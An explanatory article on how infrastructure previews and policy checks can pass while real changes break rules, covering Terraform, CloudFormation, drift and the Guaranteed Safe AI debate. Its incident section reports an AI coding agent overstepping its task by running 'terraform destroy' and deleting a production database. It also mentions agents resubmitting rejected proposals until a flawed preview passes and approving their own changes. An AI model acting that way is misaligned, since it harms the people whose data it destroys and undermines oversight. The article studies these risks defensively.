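# When an action's real result differs from its preview: why a change that passes its checks can still break a rule

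## What is a preview, and how is a rule checked against it?

Companies that run software in the cloud rarely set up their servers, networks and databases by hand. An engineer writes a description of what should exist, and a program sends the requests to the cloud provider. AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, have recently begun to write these descriptions too. A careless change can delete a live database, often irreversibly. Many of these programs therefore offer a preview, which describes the state a change should produce before the change is made.

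A preview lets a team test a change against its rules before applying it. The rules that matter here are invariants, which are conditions that the system must satisfy after every change, whoever makes it. One example is "No database accepts connections from the open internet." The usual sequence has six steps.

1. An agent or a person proposes a change.
2. A tool reads the recorded state, the description of the system from which the prediction will start. The actual state is the condition the system is really in at that moment.
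3. A predictor computes the preview from the recorded state and the proposed change. The predictor can be a planning tool, an emulator or a language model.
4. A policy program tests the invariants on the preview.
5. A person approves the change, or an automatic setting lets it through.
6. The tool applies the change to the real system.

The policy program in step 4 reads a prediction, and the prediction rests on a record. Neither is the live system.

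### Configuration, state file and plan

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, follows this sequence closely. Its users write a configuration, a set of text files that list the resources they want, such as servers, networks and access rules. Terraform keeps its recorded state in a separate state file. According to HashiCorp's *State*, the main purpose of this file is to link each resource in the configuration to a real object in the cloud. An entry named "foo" in the configuration might correspond to the server with the ID i-abcd1234 in Amazon's cloud. The file also holds a copy of each object's attributes and a list of which objects depend on which.

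Terraform keeps a record because it can't always identify the objects it manages by looking at the cloud. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* recounts that early prototypes identified objects by their tags, which failed because many resources and some cloud providers have no tags. Terraform also needs the record for deletion. To remove a server, an engineer deletes its entry from the configuration. Terraform then finds that the state file still links to a server the configuration no longer lists, and plans to destroy that server.

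The command `terraform plan` produces the preview. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the real objects by default to bring the record up to date, compares the configuration with that record, and then proposes actions that would make the two match. It changes nothing in the cloud. A user can treat the output as information only (a "speculative" plan) or save it to a file and apply that file later, in which case Terraform performs only the changes in the file.

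Terraform's core program relies on providers, plug-ins that each cover one cloud or service, to predict how resources such as Amazon's servers or Google's databases will behave. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a provider's planning function exists to "predict the approximate effect of a subsequent apply operation". The function receives the configuration, the prior state (the object as the provider last read it) and a rough merger of the two, which uses the configured value where there is one and the old value otherwise. It returns a planned state.

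The contract is a little stricter than "approximate" suggests. If the provider plans a definite value for an attribute, it must report the same value after applying the change or return an error. If it cannot predict a value, it must use a placeholder called an unknown value. The provider also plans twice, once before approval and again during the apply step, when the results of earlier changes are available. Every definite value in the first plan must reappear in the second. However, Terraform exempts providers built on its original development kit from some of the errors that enforce these rules.

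### The rule as a program

A saved plan is data, so another program can read it. Terraform can export the plan as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* defines the contents. Four parts matter for a policy check:

- `prior_state`, the state from which the plan starts;
- `configuration`, the state that the user asked for;
- `resource_changes`, the list of actions, with each object's values before and after;
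- `planned_values`, a partial description of the final state.

The example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* creates one small server. In the plan's entry for that server, the "before" value is empty because the server does not exist yet. The "after" value gives the server's machine image and size, and a separate field marks values that won't be known until the plan is applied, such as the availability zone.

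Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used program for testing such data against rules written in a language called Rego. HashiCorp's tutorial *Detect infrastructure drift and enforce OPA policies* includes a sample rule for firewall settings. The rule goes through the list of resource changes, checks the "after" value of each firewall group, and produces a message if the permitted incoming addresses include 0.0.0.0/0, the notation for every address on the internet. In the tutorial's example, an engineer under pressure tries to open a company's entry server to the whole internet instead of only the company's own address range. Terraform produces a plan without an error because the request is technically valid, but the plan fails the policy check and the firewall stays as it was. The check passes once the engineer restores the old range.

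HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that the rule returns a list of violations, and that HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, reports a pass if the list is empty. A pass therefore means that the program found no violations in the file it checked.

### Approval and apply

The effect of a failure depends on how strictly the organisation has set the policy. Failing an advisory policy only produces a warning. If a mandatory OPA policy fails, the run pauses and a user with the right permission can override the failure, according to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*. Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy system, also has a "hard-mandatory" level, at which a failure ends the run. HCP Terraform labels a run "Policy Checked" both when no mandatory policy failed and when one failed and somebody overrode it, so the label alone doesn't show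 whether a failure was overridden.

A run does not always need a person's approval. If a team has switched on auto-apply, and the change came from a new commit in the team's code repository or from a user with permission to apply changes, the run goes straight from the policy check to the apply step. Otherwise it waits until an authorised user confirms or discards it. Terraform sends the requests that alter real infrastructure only during the apply step. It then writes the result into the state file, which the next plan starts from.

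An AI agent can take part in this sequence through the Terraform MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* lists GitHub Copilot and Claude Code among the assistants that can use the server. The agent starts a run with `create_run`, fetches the plan as JSON with `get_plan_json_output`, and applies or discards the run with `action_run`. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* shows that `action_run` and the option to approve a plan automatically are both off by default, and that an administrator has to enable them through a setting for destructive operations. With that setting on, an agent can propose a change, read the preview and approve its own proposal, and the policy check may be the only independent test left. The workspace's auto-apply setting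 also seems to let changes through without a person's approval, so a team that wants a person to confirm each change should presumably check both settings.

### Other forms of preview

In Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a cluster of machines, every request to change the cluster goes to a component called the API server. To preview a change, a user can mark the request as a dry run. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff*, the server then fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or refuse a request. It returns the finished object without storing it. The `kubectl diff` command shows how that object differs from the live one.

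Terraform's provider must predict what a remote system will do, whereas the Kubernetes server runs its normal processing and skips the last step. The Kubernetes dry run therefore includes defaults and changes that a user could hardly guess from the request. The developers built it partly because the older, local dry run never contacted the server and so missed them. But the newer dry run shows only the object the server returns, and much of what a cluster does happens later.

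Database migration tools offer a more limited preview. Liquibase, which applies changes to a database in a controlled order, can report the commands it would run, written in the database language SQL. Liquibase's *What is the update SQL report?* calls this a dry-run report, which lists the pending changes, the SQL for each, and any changes that Liquibase would skip. The report does not show the tables that the commands would produce. Liquibase's *update-sql* also warns that the tool does not check whether the SQL is correct or predict errors that malformed SQL would cause. To test an invariant about the resulting tables, a team would still need to work out what the commands do, for instance by running them on a copy of the database.

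### Why test the result and not only the command

The effect of a command depends on the state of the system when it runs. The same command can remove one server out of three, which may be routine, or the only server, which causes an outage. Inspecting the command alone, for example to forbid deletions or require a person's approval for them, would be simpler, but it can miss this difference.

A sample policy in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* illustrates the difference by giving each planned action a weight and adding up the weights. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 10 and deleting one adds 100. The policy approves any plan that scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes. A plan that deletes one server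 scores 10 and also passes, whether that server was one of fifty or the last one running. The score is useful for limiting the size of a change and saves reviewers much routine work, but it cannot express a rule about what must remain.

The wording of a request also doesn't always show what it will do. In HashiCorp's tutorial on plans, the user edits a single value, a secret key that one resource depends on. The edit doesn't mention deletion, but the resulting plan calls for destroying the resource and creating a new one, because the provider cannot change that value in place. The resource in the tutorial is only a randomly generated name, so no harm follows. For a database, the same kind of plan could mean losing the data, and someone who read only the edit would have no warning.

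Some rules restrict the action itself, not its outcome. For example, HashiCorp's policy tutorial includes a rule that blocks all deployments on Fridays, and a description of the final state can't show whether anyone broke it. But rules about safety and availability mostly concern what exists after the change, so it is natural to test the resulting state. A single rule about that state covers every command that could break it, including commands the rule's author never thought of.

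### Three replicas of a database

Suppose a company keeps its customer database in three replicas, A, B and C. A replica is a full copy of the database that runs on its own server and is kept synchronized with the others. Each replica is in a different zone, a part of the cloud provider's region with its own power and network, so a failure in one zone should leave the other copies running. The company's one invariant for this database is that it must have at least two healthy replicas in different zones.

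An AI agent assigned to cut costs notices that three replicas are more than the rule requires, so it proposes removing C. In Terraform, it would do this by deleting C's entry from the configuration. The planning tool then finds C in the recorded state but not in the configuration, and computes a preview in which C is gone.

| Replica | Zone | Recorded state | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | healthy | healthy |
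| B | 2 | healthy | healthy |
| C | 3 | healthy | removed |

The policy program now looks in the preview for two replicas that are both marked healthy and are in different zones. Terraform records zones as ordinary attributes, and the zones of A and B are known because those replicas already exist. Health may have to come from a monitoring system, but a policy program can take other input along with the plan. Open Policy Agent's tutorial suggests adding the state file and live data from Amazon's cloud. In this example, the recorded state includes a health mark for every replica.

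A and B satisfy the condition, so the list of violations is empty and the check passes. An engineer looks at the plan, sees one deletion and two healthy copies left, and approves it.

The removal can still leave the company with fewer than two healthy replicas in different zones. This can happen if the record was wrong from the start, the state changed after the check, the request and starting state did not fully determine the outcome, or the preview left something out.

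## What does a passed check guarantee?

A passed check shows that the predicted state satisfies the rule. Whether the real state will also satisfy it depends on further conditions, which are easier to state exactly with some notation.

- r is the recorded state.
- s is the actual state at commit, the moment at which the change takes effect.
- a is the proposed change.
- P is the predictor, so P(r, a) is the preview.
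- E is the real effect, so E(s, a) is the state that the change actually produces.
- I is the invariant, and I(x) means that state x satisfies it.

The policy program establishes that the preview satisfies the rule, I(P(r, a)), but the team wants the real result to satisfy it, I(E(s, a)). The two expressions apply different functions to different states, so the first alone does not imply the second.

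### Premises that close the gap

Three premises are enough if they all hold.

1. Agreement: r contains, and gets right, everything in s that the result of the change or the invariant depends on.
2. Prediction: P gives the real effect. P(r, a) matches E(r, a), the result the change would have if the record were true.
3. Coverage: everything the invariant mentions is in the description, so testing the description amounts to testing the system.

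If the check passes, the preview P(r, a) satisfies I. By the prediction premise, E(r, a) then satisfies I as well. By the agreement premise, the change has the same result from s as from r in every respect that matters to the invariant, so E(s, a) also satisfies I. The coverage premise allows a program that reads only descriptions to test a rule about the real system.

For the removal of replica C, agreement means that A and B really are healthy and in zones 1 and 2 at the moment of removal, and that the entry for C links to C's server. Prediction means that the removal takes away C and leaves A and B healthy. Coverage means that the health marks and zones in the description capture what the company means by "two healthy replicas in different zones". The record can be wrong about many other things, such as C's health, which doesn't matter because C is gone after the removal.

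The agreement premise fails if the starting record is wrong or if the system changes in a relevant way after the check. The prediction premise fails if the same request and starting state can lead to different outcomes, because no single predicted state can be right every time. A detail missing from the preview can break the prediction premise if it affects the result, or the coverage premise if the rule refers to it.

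The three premises are sufficient but not necessary, since a change can satisfy the rule by luck even if all three fail. The conclusion covers only the state the change produces. If B's disk fails an hour later, the company has lost its second replica even though the check and all three premises were correct.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Any difference between P(r, a) and E(s, a) is a divergence, but many divergences don't affect whether the result breaks the rule. The table shows the possible combinations. For a failed check, the "real result" is the state the change would have produced if the team had applied it.

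| | Real result satisfies the rule | Real result breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes | Correct pass; any divergence is harmless | Missed violation |
| Check fails | False alarm | Correct refusal |

If the preview shows replica A's maintenance window on Sunday but the real one is on Monday, the error is harmless because the rule doesn't mention maintenance windows. If B has stopped working but the preview still shows it as healthy, the policy program misses a violation when it allows C to be removed. If B has recovered but the record still marks it as unhealthy, the policy program raises a false alarm and blocks a removal that would have left two healthy copies.

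Missed violations are the more dangerous error, but false alarms are harder to count, because a blocked change never produces a result to compare with the preview. People who see many false alarms may also get used to overriding the check, even when it's right.

### Predicting a set of outcomes

The prediction premise requires more accuracy than the team needs. A predictor can return a set S of possible states instead of a single state. If S contains E(s, a) and every state in S satisfies I, then E(s, a) satisfies I, even if the team doesn't know which member of S it is. S can also account for uncertainty about the starting state. If the team knows only that the starting state is one of several, S must contain the result of applying the change to each of them.

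Specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, call such a set a sound overapproximation. "Sound" means that the set includes everything that can happen, and "overapproximation" means that it may also include things that can't.

Suppose the company replaces C with a new replica, D, and the cloud provider chooses D's zone only while the change is being applied. S then has three members, one each for D in zone 1, 2 or 3. The rule holds in all three because A and B are healthy and in different zones. Now suppose the company also removes B. The rule still holds if D is healthy and in zone 2 or 3, but if D is in zone 1, A and D are in the same zone and the rule is broken. That one outcome is enough for the change to fail the check.

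A larger set of possible outcomes is more likely to contain the real one, but it also causes more false alarms. A set of all conceivable states would always contain the real outcome, but the check would then block every change, because no useful rule holds in every conceivable state.

### Margins

When a rule sets a numerical limit, the gap between the prediction and the limit is the largest error toward the limit that won't break the rule. Suppose a database's disk must be at most 80% full and the preview predicts 72%. If the real figure is lower than predicted, or at most 8 percentage points higher, the rule holds. If it is 10 points higher, the disk is 82% full and the rule is broken.

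In general, if the prediction is p, the limit is L and the real value exceeds the prediction by at most e, the rule holds whenever p + e ≤ L. The outcome set here is the interval of values up to p + e. A team that trusts its predictions only to within 10 points should test them against 70% instead of the 80% limit. It would then reject the plan in the example, even if the disk would actually have been 71% full.

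Rules based on counts have margins too. With three healthy replicas and a minimum of two, the company has one to spare, and removing C uses it up. The preview then shows exactly two healthy replicas, so if one of them is wrongly marked healthy, the change passes the check but breaks the rule. If the company had started with four healthy replicas in four zones, one wrong mark would have been harmless. A rule such as "No database accepts connections from the open internet" has no such margin, because a single exposed database breaks it.

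### Adding up the chances of error

A team may also be able to estimate how often its previews are wrong. Suppose it has these figures for one kind of change (the numbers are invented).

| Cause of a relevant divergence | Probability |
|---|---|
| The starting record is wrong | 1% |
| The state changes after the check | 2% |
| The outcome isn't fixed in advance and differs from the prediction | 0.5% |
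| The preview leaves something out | 1.5% |
| Sum | 5% |

A relevant divergence requires at least one of these causes, so its probability is at most 5%, the sum of their separate probabilities. This limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the causes are independent. If they overlap, the sum counts some cases more than once and is too high. With these figures, the chance of at least one cause is about 4.9% if the causes are independent, and 2% if the three rarer ones occur only when the most common one does.

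The sum is an upper bound on how often a result differs from its preview, and it overstates the risk of violations because many differences are harmless. If one difference in ten broke the rule, at most 0.5% of changes would violate it. But the bound holds only if the list of causes is complete, since the sum omits any cause that nobody thought of.

The rates should also come from changes that passed the check. If only half of all proposals pass, a 5% divergence rate among all proposals could mean 10% among those that passed, because every divergent proposal might have passed. This is a particular concern when an AI agent revises a rejected proposal until some version passes, since that version may pass only because its preview is wrong.

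### Where machine-checked proofs have failed

Software with machine-checked proofs is a useful test of this reasoning. A computer has checked every step of the proof, so if the software still fails, the fault is probably in an assumption or in the checking tools. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They read the code and specifications, ran the systems while a test program duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether bugs found in one system also existed in the others.

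The paper reports 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. (One passage gives four for the tools, but the full list has three.) The researchers found none in the protocols the machines use to coordinate, in more than eight months of searching.

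The shim-layer bugs resemble failures of the prediction premise, because the real environment behaved differently from the one the proofs assumed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, and a crash between the two steps lost data. In another Verdi bug, a server crashed inside code generated from the proved part when a second machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover that code's memory use.

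Chapar's developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties assumed in the proof hold. This is correct, and a passed policy check likewise gives a guarantee that holds if its premises hold.

The remaining bugs point to two further, unstated premises of the derivation above: the invariant must express what the team wants, and the policy program must test it properly. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, because they understood the promised kind of consistency differently and already knew about the omission. But an application that relied on each request being carried out exactly once could still have produced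 wrong results.

One of IronFleet's build tools had a more basic fault. It read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a second one reporting that the proving program had crashed. When this happened, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted something false.

A policy check on a preview could fail in a similar way. An empty list of violations counts as a pass, so a rule with a misspelled field name might let every plan through. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing verifiers on cases that should fail. Their test kit, which included such tests along with simulated network and disk faults, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A team can test its policy program the same way, by giving it a preview that breaks the rule and confirming that it reports a violation.

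Proofs can still be useful. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four deployed systems without proofs. Of the 555 reports in their sample, 12 concerned the protocols, where the verified systems had no known bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were prototypes with fewer features and they searched the two groups by different methods. Three verified systems are also a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. Still, it is informative that the bugs found in the verified systems were mostly where proved code met everything else, often in components of only a few hundred lines. An infrastructure preview has a similar weak point wherever the predictor relies on an assumption about the cloud provider.

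### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same structure to make AI systems safe in general. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. These correspond closely to the predictor, the invariant and the policy program.

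Under the paper's definition, the system must satisfy the specification "with respect to the world model". The definition also requires the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate them. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so the model can give a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check every one.

One of the strictest kinds of world model in the paper is a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. Leaving probabilities aside, let d(s) be the description of a real state s, and let P return a set of descriptions. P is sound if d(E(s, a)) is in P(d(s), a) for every state s and change a. In other words, the predictions made from a description of the real state must include the description of whatever state the real system reaches.

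Dalrymple and colleagues also show how a small chance of error accumulates. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proven to meet its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a hypothetical error rate of 0.1% per change, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 changes but only 37% for 1,000. The real probability may be much higher, since many errors are harmless, but the guarantee becomes weak for an agent that makes many changes.

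Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs can only concern simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He adds that a useful proof would need detailed and complete data about the world's initial conditions, which is a demanding form of the agreement premise. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

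Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right, but neither shows that the assumptions are true. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system can correct its plan as it goes and needs only one plan to work, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

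Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, gave a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argues that a guarantee needs the model to be accurate, not exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact figure or having complete initial data. This answers the claim that any imperfection in a model ruins the guarantee, but leaves open whether the set of outcomes the model allows can be small enough to be useful.

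One of Ammann's own examples shows the difficulty. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, researchers might check its proteins and reject the virus if any of them could help it enter a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also raise false alarms by rejecting some helpful gene therapies.

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and asked for a working demonstration. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, answered that engineers can design systems so that the proof stays manageable. For machines that make DNA, he would have a safety board approve a list of sequences instead of trying to prove which ones are harmless. The proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything not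 on the list. This makes the proof much easier, but safety then depends on the board's judgement.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raised the possibility that a program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, a proof would need a description of every outside system the program might affect. Omohundro's approach works best where designers can limit what the program can reach.

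Ammann recommends watching the running system and switching to a more cautious mode if its behaviour departs from the model. The critic also thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, and objects only that it would be pointless for someone who believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional, so monitoring is still useful for testing whether the condition holds. However, it detects an error only after something has happened, which may be too late if the change has deleted data.

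Ammann considers the approach best suited to well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Cloud infrastructure seems to fit in part. People designed it, and a predictor can often list the possible outcomes of a request, such as the three zones in which a new replica might start. Failures and other people's changes are harder to bound. In the replica example, B could fail just before C is removed, leaving only one healthy replica. A fully cautious check would include that outcome and have to refuse the removal, so allowing the removal means relying on B to stay healthy until the commit.

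## How can the preview start from the wrong state?

A preview can be wrong because the record it starts from doesn't match the system. This difference between a system's recorded or declared configuration and its actual one is called configuration drift. The predictor may correctly work out the change's effect on the recorded state, but the system is actually in a different state. In the notation of the previous section, P(r, a) matches E(r, a), but r differs from s.

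Suppose two weeks before the AI agent proposes removing replica C, an engineer deleted replica B by hand because a fault in it was slowing down the other two. The engineer meant to restore it but forgot. The Terraform files and the state file still list B.

| Replica | Recorded state | Actual state | Preview | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| B | healthy | gone | healthy | gone |
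| C | healthy | healthy | removed | removed |

If the planning tool relies on this record, the policy program finds two healthy replicas in different zones and reports no violations. Removing C then leaves A as the only copy. An engineer who compared the planned action with the one performed would find no difference.

"Recorded or declared" covers two situations. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three descriptions of the same infrastructure: the configuration files, the state file, and what the cloud returns when queried. The cloud has no central list of resources, so a tool has to query each one separately. The preview starts from the wrong state if the state file is out of date. If the state file is current but nobody has added a manual change to the configuration, the preview starts from the right state,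 but the plan will undo that change.

### Where drift comes from

Many manual changes are deliberate and sensible. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and describe three typical situations in which engineers bypass their configuration files. During an outage, they need a fix immediately. When they tune performance, they try many settings, and clicking a button is quicker than editing and deploying code for each trial. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging that the configuration files don't support well. Drift arises when nobody copies the change back into the files.

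Automated systems cause drift too. Auto-scaling changes the number of servers, and Amazon's cloud, AWS, can install minor database upgrades automatically. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* also describes how one set of resources can attach an access policy to a role that belongs to another, separately managed set, which changes the role's permissions without any edit to the role's own template.

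A failed change can leave a wrong record behind. If an apply step stops halfway, only some of the resources exist. An apply can also fail without an error. In an example from *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), a server starts without its intended firewall group because of a fault inside the cloud, but Terraform reports success.

The record itself can also go missing, or somebody can replace it with an old copy. The preview may then be wrong about every resource, even though nothing in the cloud has changed.

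Some apparent drift is a false alarm. HashiCorp describes a support case in which plans kept showing unexpected changes, mostly to tags and optional settings, although the cloud's audit logs contained no manual changes. The customer had not pinned the provider version, so a newer one had been installed automatically, with different defaults and different handling of empty values. The customer became reluctant to apply changes in production until the team pinned the version and cleaned up the settings.

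### How common is it?

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how often records are wrong when a team makes a plan. The closest figure is for one cause, changes made by hand. The monitoring company Datadog searched its customers' AWS logs for March 2025 and found that at least 38% of organisations deployed resources in production by hand (*State of DevSecOps*, 2025). Datadog counted an organisation if every AWS account the organisation monitored with Datadog contained at least one of nine kinds of manual action, such as launching a server or opening a firewall port. It assumed that at least one of those accounts was a production account.

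In the same logs, 80% of organisations used at least one infrastructure-as-code tool, such as Terraform, and some of them also made manual deployments. But the 38% is not a drift rate, because a manual deployment causes drift only if it changes something the files describe, or should describe, and nobody updates the files.

Survey figures are more alarming but rest on weaker evidence. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), a third of respondents tied drift to a costly production incident, and nearly 20% had no process for detecting or correcting it. Firefly sells drift-management tools, and the responses were self-reported.

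Experiments on drift usually introduce it artificially. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a program called tfdrift, which sorts drift by severity, on more than 150 Terraform workspaces in a test environment. Of the 62 changes introduced, 34 came from autoscaling and only 8 affected security. The program kept 17 of the 62 alerts, including 7 of the 8 security changes. (The paper reports this as 94%, but 7 out of 8 is 87.5%.) These proportions reflect the test's design, so they can't show what drift looks like in real companies. The program couldn't scan 80% of the workspaces at first because files with required settings were missing. A failed scan can't detect drift, so a team should treat its result as "unknown", not "clean".

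### What a refresh does

Terraform's main defence against drift is the refresh, a step that reads the real objects and runs by default before every plan. If an object's current settings differ from the state file, the provider must decide whether the difference matters. It keeps the recorded version if the cloud has returned the same value in another form, and uses the new value if it has really changed.

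In the replica example, a successful refresh would show that B is gone. The configuration still lists B, so Terraform would plan to create a new B and delete C. The predicted final state again has two replicas in different zones and may well pass the check. But an engineer who expected only a deletion would also see a creation and could ask why. This matters because a new replica needs time to copy the data, and until then A may be the only complete copy.

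A refresh can miss changes. HashiCorp calls it "always a best effort operation" in its description of the change lifecycle, and gives two reasons. First, some attributes are write-only, meaning the cloud accepts a value, such as a password, but never returns it, so Terraform can't tell if somebody has changed it. Second, the cloud may have gained features that the installed version of the provider can't read. Suppose a cloud introduces a switch that pauses replication, and an engineer uses it on B. An older provider would still find B's server running with its usual settings, so the record would look correct while B's data fell further behind.

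Terraform may not report a change even when a refresh detects it. According to HashiCorp, Terraform may report a change made outside Terraform if that change could have caused another action in the plan. The absence of a drift message therefore doesn't prove that nothing has drifted.

Users can also turn off the refresh with `-refresh=false`, which HashiCorp documents for both planning and applying. The preview then uses whatever the state file contained after its last update. Even when it runs, a refresh reads only objects that the state file already lists, so it can't find a resource that was never recorded.

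A refresh can make a correct record wrong. In the example in HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, a server runs in one AWS region, and the user changes a setting so that Terraform looks in another. Terraform doesn't find the server there and reports it as deleted, although it is still running in the original region. Wrong login credentials can make every object appear deleted, and HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that the older `terraform refresh` command could then remove them all from the record without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp recommends a refresh-only plan instead, which lets a person review the proposed changes to the record first.

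If a user accepts a wrong correction of this kind, the next ordinary plan will propose creating everything again.

### The DataTalks.Club incident

In February 2026 a missing state file had the same result, and the attempt to clean up destroyed a live system. Alexey Grigorev, who was responsible for the system, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published under the name alexeyondata.

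Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move the AI Shipping Labs website to AWS. He already used Terraform to run the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He added the new site to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

At about 10 pm on 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He noticed a long list of resources being created, which made no sense because the infrastructure already existed. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to build everything from scratch. He cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

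He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the course platform.

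The agent then wrote that it couldn't finish the job as planned and would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. The database's automated snapshots also disappeared.

AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table, which held course answers, had 1,943,200 rows that would have been lost permanently without the snapshot.

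The 10 pm plan was a preview built from an empty state file. It correctly described what Terraform would do, but it left out the existing system, so it showed one database when the real result would have been two. A refresh couldn't have corrected this, because Terraform had no recorded objects to look up. The plan would also have passed many sensible policies. It contained no deletions, and it included a production database, so it would have satisfied a rule requiring one. A person noticed the problem because they knew roughly how long the list of changes should be.

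When the destroy command ran an hour later, Terraform's state was no longer empty or badly wrong. Terraform was using an older state file that described production well enough for it to find and delete the real resources. Grigorev thought the command covered only the new duplicates, but the file covered the course platform and probably didn't list the duplicates, since it was older than they were. Terraform can also produce a plan for a destroy command, and that plan would presumably have listed the production database. A person reading it could have stopped the command, and so could a policy requiring the database to exist. Grigorev's timeline mentions automatic approval, which skips this review.

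Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, reviews every plan himself, and has moved the state file to shared storage on AWS so that a new computer starts from the same record as the old one. He also added deletion protection and independent backups. Shared storage should keep the file from going missing again, but manual changes in the cloud can still make the record just as wrong.

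### Comparing three states in CloudFormation

A tool can make drift easier to notice by including the live system in the preview. CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, uses files called templates, and its previews are called change sets. A standard change set compares the new template with the last one the team deployed and ignores drift. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced drift-aware change sets, which also compare the actual state.

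AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* describes an example in which a team has deployed a small program with 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 MB by hand. Later another developer, who doesn't know about the fix, changes the template from 128 MB to 256 MB. A standard change set compares only those two values, so it shows the memory doubling, when deploying the change would actually halve it and might bring the outage back. A drift-aware change set shows all three values, so the developer can change the template to 512 MB before deploying.

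In AWS's second example, a developer opens a port for remote login while debugging and forgets to close it. The template allows only web traffic and hasn't changed, so a standard change set shows no changes. A policy program that read only the template would also find nothing wrong. The drift-aware change set shows the open port and the change that would close it.

The tool treats the two manual changes much the same, but the team wants to keep the extra memory and remove the open port. By default, a drift-aware change set makes every resource match the template, even those the developer didn't edit, so a person has to decide which differences to keep. Someone who approves the change set carelessly could undo an emergency fix that a standard change set would have left alone.

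Drift-aware change sets also have blind spots, some of them similar to those of Terraform's refresh. For passwords and other write-only properties, CloudFormation uses the previously deployed value because it can't read the real one. It also uses the previous template for resource types that don't support drift detection, and for 27 other types that AWS lists, including one that manages database connections. If AWS manages a property, such as the size of an auto-scaling group, the change set keeps the live value unless the developer has changed that property in the template.

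For each property, a CloudFormation change set at least shows whether the "before" value comes from the actual state or from the previous deployment. A policy program could use this label to reject a preview, or send it to a person, when a value that the rule depends on comes only from the previous deployment's template. Even the actual state is read when the change set is created, so the preview won't include anything that happens between then and when the team executes it.

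### Updating the configuration with an AI agent

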